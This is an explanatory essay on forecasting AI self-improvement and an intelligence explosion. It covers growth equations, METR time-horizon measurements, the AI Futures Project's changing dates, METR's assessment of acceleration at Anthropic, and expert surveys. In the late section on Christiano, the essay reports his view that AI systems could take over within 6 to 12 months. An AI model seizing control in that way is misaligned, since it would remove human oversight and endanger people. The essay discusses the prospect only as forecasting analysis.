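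Results from tests of research ability are mixed. An automated system produced ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be looser than in the main programme. AI systems often beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

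This unevenness could produce short bursts of acceleration. Suppose that training a system involves two steps, and AI makes only one of them cheaper. Total cost falls quickly at first, then levels off once the other step accounts for nearly all of it. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, the best possible improvement is a factor of two. A product above 1 this year would therefore not guarantee one above 1 next year.

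### Why generation time matters

In all these equations, each improvement immediately starts to help with the next. Real AI systems improve in rounds, and Ord shows that including the length of a round, called the generation time, changes which kinds of growth are possible.

Take dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, with time in years. The curve reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose that researchers can use their gains only at the end of each year, so that each round adds A² to A:

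1 → 2 → 6 → 42 → 1,806 → 3,263,442

After five years A has passed three million, and its growth is still speeding up. But A is finite on every date, because any period contains only a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any growth rule, however steep, if rounds can't become shorter than some minimum.

Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the lengths of the infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total and A grows past every limit as the rounds continue. Solomonoff's doubling series meets both conditions.

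The first condition is surprisingly strict. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their lengths shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, so A never reaches infinity in finite time, even if it grows enormously in every round. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the lengths add up to about 101 years. A then reaches infinity after about 101 years, even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A.

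So an infinity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord considers this very unlikely, even though an AI agent can already rewrite the instructions and tools around its own model in seconds. He expects the gains from such rewrites to run out quickly unless the model itself improves, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies could shorten this by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving an existing model, though nobody has shown how far that can go.

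If each round takes at least some minimum time, and doubling A more than doubles its gains per round, A grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. The standard equation, where rounds have no length, never produces this kind of growth. For example, suppose A grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points. A then follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date, although the first three months would look like the start of a hyperbola.

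No measurement over a limited period can prove that an infinity is coming. Returns above 1 this year are evidence of acceleration, but whether an infinity follows depends on the returns and the generation time at levels nobody has reached.

Progress could still be very fast without the infinity. If automation made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. Li and colleagues also find that r still matters when feedback arrives after a fixed delay. If r is above 1, the number of doublings that A has completed is eventually multiplied by r in each delay period. With r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, that number would grow about 3.7-fold a year.

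### A spread of dates

The standard model gives a single date for reaching infinity. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random times, so the date follows a probability distribution, but whether the model reaches infinity still depends only on whether r is above 1.

In the example with λ − β = 0.39, suppose each improvement doubles efficiency and the expected wait for the first is 4.5 months. The infinity then comes after 19 months on average, with a 5 per cent chance each that it comes before 9.7 months or after 32. Most of this uncertainty comes from the first few waits, which are the longest.

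Smaller improvements make the date more predictable, because random delays average out. The standard deviation is about 37 per cent of the expected wait if each improvement doubles efficiency, and about 4 per cent if each raises it by 1 per cent. Real research probably produces both large and small improvements. For the same average wait, unequal improvements make the date less predictable than equal ones.

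A forecaster who knows every parameter of the model becomes more certain in calendar time as the date approaches, but her uncertainty stays the same relative to the time left. This is because, after any number of improvements, the process looks like a faster copy of itself. When the expected wait for the next doubling has fallen to a week, the average time left is 4.2 weeks, with a 90 per cent range from 2.1 to 7.1 weeks, so the top of the range is still more than three times the bottom.

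Anyone who needs time to respond should therefore act early. In the same example, a twelve-month response has a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the infinity only if it starts while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The expected doubling time is 4.5 months when automation begins, which is already too late for a 95 per cent chance. Li and colleagues present such figures as illustrations of the model, not as forecasts.

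Uncertainty about r has an even larger effect. If values just above 1 are plausible, as Tadepalli's estimate suggests, some of the possible waits are extremely long. The probability of waiting longer than t then falls only in proportion to 1/t, and the average wait is infinite even if we assume that r is above 1. A forecaster in this position can still give a median date, but an average date has no meaning. (Forecasters who build such equations into calendar forecasts usually report medians.)

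### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), questions the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that its defenders need strong evidence because it requires fast growth for a long time, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down.

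His first reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Ideas do get harder to find, but the research-feedback equation already includes this through β. An 18-fold rise is just over four doublings of effort, and chip density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. The calculation counts all research spending, including equipment, so the returns to labour alone would be lower. Still, the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find doesn't show that self-improvement must fade.

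Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and he points to the physical and financial limits on hardware. This argument is stronger than the one that ideas get harder to find, because nobody has measured how many experiments an automated laboratory would need. Fast automation could overcome a shortage of human labour, but by itself it can't create chips or shorten a three-month training run. Physical limits leave room for many more doublings, so they affect how far an explosion could go more than whether it could start.

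Another of his reasons is that ability grows more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in chess ratings. As with CITP's chart, this pattern depends on the scale. Ord adds that taking a logarithm can't remove an infinity, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But both sides need an agreed scale, because without one it's unclear what "many times more intelligent than people" means, or what it means for intelligence to grow more slowly than compute.

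Thorstad then examines two philosophical arguments for the hypothesis. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. He argued that someone like Turing was only somewhat more intelligent than the average person but could contribute far more to machine design. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers a small range of intelligence at one moment in history, so it can't show that the proportion holds through many rounds of redesign. The objection also applies to the estimates of r, which come from a few years of human research.

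In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the speed of a system's improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. He gave several reasons why the resistance might be low, such as the chance that a single missing insight holds AI back. Thorstad thinks these reasons could explain a sudden jump but not sustained growth, because an insight that removes one obstacle leaves the next one in place.

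These criticisms are strongest against the hypothesis as Thorstad defines it. Chan and colleagues describe a much smaller intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen in months. In the example with r = 1.39, the pace of progress rises tenfold after 8.5 doublings of software efficiency, so returns would have to stay high only through those doublings. Progress could then slow well before machines became many times more intelligent than people.

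The acceleration could also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve AI software from those that matter in the wider economy. Machines might become extremely good at making programs efficient, where a computer can check the result in seconds, but improve much more slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge. Software efficiency would then accelerate, as the equation predicts, but most of what people mean by intelligence would not.

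## From 2020: dates from training compute and measured AI ability

The equations for research feedback describe what happens after AI systems take over AI research, but not when they will do so. Since 2020, forecasters have tried to estimate that date in two ways. At first they estimated how much computation it would take to train a capable enough system and when somebody could afford it. Once AI systems could do useful work, forecasters measured what the systems could do and extended the trend.

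### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which would raise economic growth about tenfold. She estimated when someone could afford to train a system as powerful as a brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated when a computer could run one.

Let F be the number of operations it would take to train such a system with the software of 2020. The largest training run that anyone could manage in year t, measured in the same units, is:

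S(t) × P(t) × E(t)

S is the money someone would spend on one training run, P is the number of operations a dollar buys, and E is software efficiency relative to 2020. The forecast date is the year in which S × P × E reaches F.

Nobody knows F, so Cotra took several estimates from biology. They ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, to about 10⁴¹, the computation performed by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. She gave most weight to figures in between, for training artificial neural networks roughly as powerful as a brain. Those figures differ mainly in how long a system must act before it learns whether it has succeeded, because each training example takes more computation when feedback is slow. The combined forecast had a median of about 2050.

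In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. One reason was that she now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough to lead to economic transformation, and such a system seemed easier to train than one that could transform the economy directly.

According to a retrospective by Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, her forecasts for spending and the price of computation have held up well. Her forecast for software was far too low. She expected efficiency to improve by 30 per cent a year, an estimate taken mainly from one study of image recognition, but it improved by about 200 per cent a year. Compounded over six years, that is a gain of about 730-fold instead of fivefold.

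As with Kurzweil's date, an error in a growth rate matters much more than an error in F. Suppose that spending doubles every two years, the price of computation halves every two and a half, and software efficiency improves by 30 per cent a year. The largest possible training run grows about 2.4-fold a year, so a tenfold error in F moves the date by 2.6 years. If software efficiency triples each year instead of improving by 30 per cent, the largest run grows 5.6-fold a year, and a wait of 30 years shrinks to about 15.

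The lowest anchor turned out to be too low by itself. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the estimate for a human childhood, and economic growth did not speed up. Later forecasting models added AI's contribution to AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's version predicted AGI in 2040 when he built it, but predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and software.

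### How METR measures a time horizon

By 2025 forecasters had an alternative to comparisons with the brain. METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a few seconds and many hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks and used the typical time of a successful attempt as the task's length. For some long tasks, they had to estimate the length.

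An AI system then attempts every task, and METR fits a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b measures how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, that probability is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the time the AI system takes. A system with a horizon of 12 hours might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes, or fail after five.

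A system's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures give a b of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. On tasks eight times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, the system would succeed 23 per cent of the time.

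The curve is most reliable when a system passes some tasks and fails others of similar length. The best systems now pass nearly all the short and medium tasks, so the point where success falls to one half depends on a few very long ones. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 6 to 98 hours. A correction to the analysis in March lowered it to about 12 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

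### From twelve hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from 12 hours, the horizon has to double

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 times

METR's figures give different doubling times for different periods. The table counts from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | Period it reflects | Days needed | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 338 | January 2027 |
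| 131 days | Since 2023 | 498 | June 2027 |
| 207 days | Roughly since 2019 | 786 | April 2028 |

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that growth rose from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year recently, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small share of their computing budgets, but once it becomes a large share, that spending can grow little faster than the budgets themselves.

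Even if the horizon reaches a month in January 2027, an intelligence explosion follows only on several further assumptions:

1. The trend continues where nobody can measure it. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon would have passed 100 hours by November 2026, far above what METR's tasks can confirm.
2. Success half the time is enough. The 80 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, and at the same fast pace it would reach a month only in November 2027. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged 80 per cent success on month-long tasks unlikely by the start of 2028.
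3. The tests resemble real work. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring. In a 2025 METR study of 18 real programming tasks, an earlier Claude model passed the automatic tests on 38 per cent, but none of its work was ready to use.
4. A system that can do long software tasks can do the rest of AI research too, including deciding which experiments are worth running.
5. Companies have enough chips to run many such systems and their experiments.
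6. Returns to research effort (r) are above 1, and stay there for long enough.

A forecaster who doubts any one of these can accept the whole table and still expect no explosion in 2027.

### AI 2027 and its later dates

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to quantify most of these assumptions. It has also publicly revised its forecast dates and explained why, so readers can see what evidence led to the changes.

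*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence in 2027. The group chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, but their medians were later because each of them thought superintelligence might take much longer. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

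That June a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates. One of its main targets was a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the infinitely many doublings together take:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. The starting value also hardly affects the date of a finite target. Ten doublings take 29 months on this curve and twenty take 40, so starting with a horizon 1,000 times shorter would delay the same target by less than a year. The forecast came mostly from the assumed shape of the curve, as von Foerster's date had. One argument for such a shape is that a system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. But that doesn't show that the doublings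 are already speeding up, or by how much.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model and pushed back its dates for the full automation of coding by three to five years. It attributes the change mainly to better modelling and less to new evidence. In the old model, AI sped up research a good deal before it could do all the coding, and this effect was smaller in the new one. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, now put the median at mid-2032, with a 10 per cent chance by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance after 2085.

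Progress in early 2026 reversed part of the change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. METR's revised test had shown a faster trend, and new models had kept to it, so Kokotajlo now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the 80 per cent horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

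Starting from 70 minutes in February 2026, a plain exponential with the old values reaches its target in about October 2031. The two changes move that date to September 2029. The further move to mid-2028 depends on the assumption that the doublings get faster, which titotal had criticized.

### From time horizons to uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to depend less on METR's test, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. Their preferred measure was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer. They assumed that uplift minus 1, the extra speed, grows exponentially. In August Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra speed was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. This gives:

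5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

or about May 2028, close to the earlier date. But no one has measured today's uplift well. The lowest figure he considered plausible was 1.04, from a METR study of programmers. Starting there, the same sum gives about 44 months, or April 2030. He relied on other evidence for the higher figure, including a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4.

By then the group had also graded its scenario, judging that reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. Such a grade depends heavily on which measures go into it. In an exchange in the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic objected that an earlier grade of 65 per cent mostly reflected test scores and data centres, while measured uplift was only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. A member of the group replied that the revenue of the leading AI companies had since overtaken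 the scenario's forecast. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but uplift, on which the scenario was far ahead of reality, is closer to the cause of an intelligence explosion.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, gave better evidence on that cause. A METR team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. It studied internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews.

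METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80 per cent of it came from the use of AI in research.

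The forecasts that followed depend mostly on that guess, which is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes informal polls in which employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do.

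The estimated acceleration also depends on the choice of data and method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Part of the case also depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October.

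METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the visit. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too, in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

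### "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All"

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. (The index had accelerated by 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7.) That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

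They forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Everyone in the group now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

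They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
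| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that software can improve itself without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the methods use data from one company and several use the same METR estimate. The last method also relies on the few model runs that produced the observed speed-up, which the model had assigned a very low probability. Those runs may match for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which rules out some of the runs, the date moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion, and warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors.

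Another possibility is that the model was roughly right and METR's central estimate is too high. At the lower end of METR's range, Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that gain, the speed-up from AI is 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

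In December 2025 the group assumed that partly automated research would bring only a small speed-up, which made its forecast dates for an explosion years later. In November 2026 it accepted one report that the speed-up was large, and the dates became earlier again. Further good measurements of the speed-up at several companies would do more to settle the date than another refinement of the model.

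### Christiano's warning and the replies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, went further in November, speaking for himself in three days of lectures and a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster will kill very many people or the government will be overthrown.

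These statements are about what might happen and are not median dates, and a disaster of that kind could come before AI systems surpass people at everything. They are striking because Christiano was the best-known defender of a gradual take-off in 2018. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and world output is still growing at about 3 per cent. If machines took over in 2027, they would do so without the gradual economic warning he once expected.

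Cotra, who now works at METR, has also moved her forecast much earlier than her previous median of 2050. Mother Jones quotes her saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She thinks the debate most needs more and better evidence. Cotra, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all changed their forecasts in response to the same few facts about Anthropic, so the three changes don't independently confirm a near date.

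Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and worries that others now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. But if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028. He asks why one report changed people's forecasts so much when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend for months. If the forecasters had underrated those statements, part of the November jump corrects that mistake rather than reflecting a change in the world that month.

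Later in November OpenAI published its own figures, which Mother Jones describes as richer than METR's and much less dramatic. On a measure similar to the one behind the doubling at Anthropic, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, even though many employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. This small increase is the best evidence against the revision. If AI that can program well were enough to double the pace of research, the effect should appear at both companies. Anthropic may have better internal models or use them better, or its index may overstate the change.

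In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses records of how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI to show that AI systems complete much shorter tasks in practice than on METR's tests. Inside OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would imply. Naam's explanation is that a computer can score a task only if success is clear, so tests leave out the messy work that fills most of a real project. His comparison bears directly on whether the tests resemble real work, but it includes little from Anthropic, the company with the strongest signs of acceleration. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so outsiders know less about its daily work than about that of the other companies.

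### Surveys, markets and slower dates

Most experts outside this circle give later dates, for events that are often harder to achieve.

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and the median answer was 2116. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could do every job, so this date ought to be close to 2047. The 69-year gap shows how strongly the wording of a question affects the answer, and suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

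The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. The experts' figures imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of the 80 per cent. The institute warns that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

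The dates were much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. In late July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a set of tests in conversation, reasoning, mathematics and a video game. About 1,900 gave October 2032 for the "first general AI", which must also pass a harder Turing test and control a robot well enough to build a model car from instructions. An AI that automated all AI research in 2027 might still not meet the second definition because it lacked a good robot.

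| Source | Made | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Better than strong professionals at all mainly non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
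| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI, with robotics | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, with no slowdown | 2027 |

Only the forecast in the last row takes METR's report into account. The other forecasts may have changed since they were made, and the 2023 survey predates most of the AI abilities in dispute.

Some critics argue that today's AI lacks a particular ability. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because language models can't keep learning from experience as an employee does. He based that estimate on how long similar problems had taken to solve, so it would shrink if automation fit several years of research into one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, arguing that predicting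 text does not give a machine a working understanding of the physical world. If he is right, even fully automated research on today's methods might not produce general intelligence. His objection would not rule out an AI that is superhuman at AI research, since that work takes place mostly inside computers.

### What a slowdown would do to the dates

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies developed AI as fast as is technically feasible. AI Impacts likewise asked researchers in its survey to assume that science continues without major disruption. Forecasters answering a question on Metaculus predict what will actually happen, so they have to allow for laws, wars and pauses.

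To turn a forecast without a slowdown into one that allows for it, let F(t) be the chance that the event happens by date t if nobody slows down. Suppose there is a probability q that everyone stops for a period d before the event. Then:

P(event by t) = (1 − q) F(t) + q F(t − d)

Take someone who gives a superhuman AI researcher a 5 per cent chance by the end of 2026 and a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2027. If she also sees an even chance of a one-year halt starting immediately, her forecast for the end of 2027 falls to:

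0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% ≈ 33%

She has changed her mind about politics, not about machines.

Slowing down without stopping delays the singularity in proportion to the time left. In the hyperbolic equation, halving the constant k doubles that time, so it adds ten months if ten months remain but only two weeks if two weeks remain.

A real pause would probably delay the event by less than its own length. If companies stop training but researchers keep developing ideas and factories keep making chips, companies can use the accumulated ideas and chips when training resumes. If only one company pauses, its competitors also keep working. If it leads them by six months and pauses for a year, it delays the date when someone first reaches the goal by at most six months, and by less if the others learn from its published work. A pause by all companies avoids that problem, but it requires a way to check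 that everyone complies.

A slowdown is hard to agree on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, while METR's team was still measuring how fast Anthropic had become. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, did not. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which they hope will prevent what they forecast. If the pause takes place, what happens by the end of 2027 won't test whether they were right about the technology.
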